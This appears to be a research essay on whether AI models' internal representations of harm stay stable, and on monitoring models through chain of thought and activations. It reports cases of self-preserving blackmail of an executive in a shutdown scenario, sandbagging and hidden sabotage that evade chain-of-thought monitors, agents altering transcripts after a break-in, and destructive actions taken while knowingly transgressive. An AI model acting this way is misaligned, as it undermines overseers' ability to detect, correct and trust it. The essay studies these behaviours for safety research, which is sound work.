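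| Rule | Cut-off | Merger's score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering alone | 0.5 | 0 | Harmless |
| End of a person alone | 0.5 | 1 | Harmful |
| Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.71 | Exactly on the boundary |

All three rules classify the training examples perfectly. Normally a researcher could choose between them by collecting more labels, but here there are no established human judgments to collect, and people might disagree even after long thought. The direction still produces a number for the merger, but the way we use the word "harm" doesn't determine what that number means.

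The ontology problem is that a value defined in one set of concepts may have no clear translation into another. A more capable system could make this worse by splitting harm into several concepts that people rarely need to separate, so that the old harm direction became an average of them. It could also sort acts by a property people have no word for. In either case, the old direction could keep working on familiar examples, where the different concepts agree.

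There is little evidence that stronger models are replacing our concepts, and some evidence against it. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most neurons in large language models are understandable. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3 32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of the neuron responses had one main function, often with minor related ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these claims in *I Can See Everything* (2026), considers the work important but warns that the 90% isn't comparable with an earlier figure of 1.7%. Understandable neurons also don't solve the ontology problem, because people could label a neuron "harm" based on the familiar cases that activate it and still not know how it would respond to the merger.

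### Frontier models' written reasoning

Developers often monitor a reasoning model by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that this has become harder. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes concealed sabotage.

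Most of this evidence comes from such adversarial tests, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in seemingly unrelated text. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. The results therefore show that Astra can conceal more, but not that it usually does. They also don't show whether its activations contain a simple direction for harm. According to the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI doesn't yet use other methods that rely on the model's internals, though it is investing in alternatives.

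Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He gives this as a reason to develop monitors that read activations.

Investigators still depend on text. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR's report doesn't contain the word "activation". Henry also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team as saying that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting over long chains of thought, so reading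 the activations might not have been practical.

### Frontier models' activations

The evidence from activations comes mostly from Anthropic, which has used interpretability methods in its safety assessments. Its February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 used several, including sparse autoencoders. It also used the method from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training rewards accurate rebuilding, not truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

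Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behavior. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an invented scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Before the model replied, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". When they removed the directions for about 30 words like "fake" and "fictional", the model said it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

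The model still declined in the other 167, often writing that blackmail was wrong, so its good behaviour evidently didn't depend only on recognising a test. But the moral explanation comes from the model's written reasoning, and the researchers didn't ablate a moral direction to check whether the model relied on one.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The company's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware the actions were transgressive as it took them. This is the most direct evidence that a frontier model can keep a representation of wrongdoing, and that the representation may fail to control what the model does. It doesn't show that the representation is a single direction or that it would work on unfamiliar kinds of wrongdoing. Gurnee and colleagues also caution that well-practised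 misbehaviour might bypass the representations the lens reads.

### Measurements on successive models

Researchers could test persistence by repeating the same measurements during a long training run and on each new model in a series.

| Measurement | Result against persistence | Result against the case for change |
|---|---|---|
| Refit moral probes during long reinforcement learning | Accuracy falls while probes for tense and topic hold steady | Accuracy holds as tasks move further from human text |
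| Ablate the moral direction in each new model | Judgments and conduct depend on it less and less | The effect stays as large or grows |
| Penalise a harm probe's score in one of two copies | The score falls but misconduct doesn't | Both fall, and new probes find no hidden harm signal |
| Read the harm direction throughout long tasks | It stops predicting what the model does | It predicts conduct as well as in short tasks |
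| Compare several harm directions on unjudged acts | They disagree more in stronger models | They agree at least as often |

Researchers should test the probes on difficult cases, such as wrongs described in mild language, because accuracy on easy ones is already near 100%. They should also keep the test cases private so that models aren't trained on them. If an old direction fails but a refitted one works as well as the old one did, the information has only moved, which isn't evidence against either side. Agreement about unjudged acts would show that the concept is stable, but not that people would accept the resulting judgments.

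Outsiders can already run most of these tests on open models, but testing frontier models requires the developer's cooperation. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 giving four outside assessors access to resources such as model checkpoints. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse models' internals and monitor training runs. It could also run moral probes on those checkpoints, ideally using test cases fixed before training begins.
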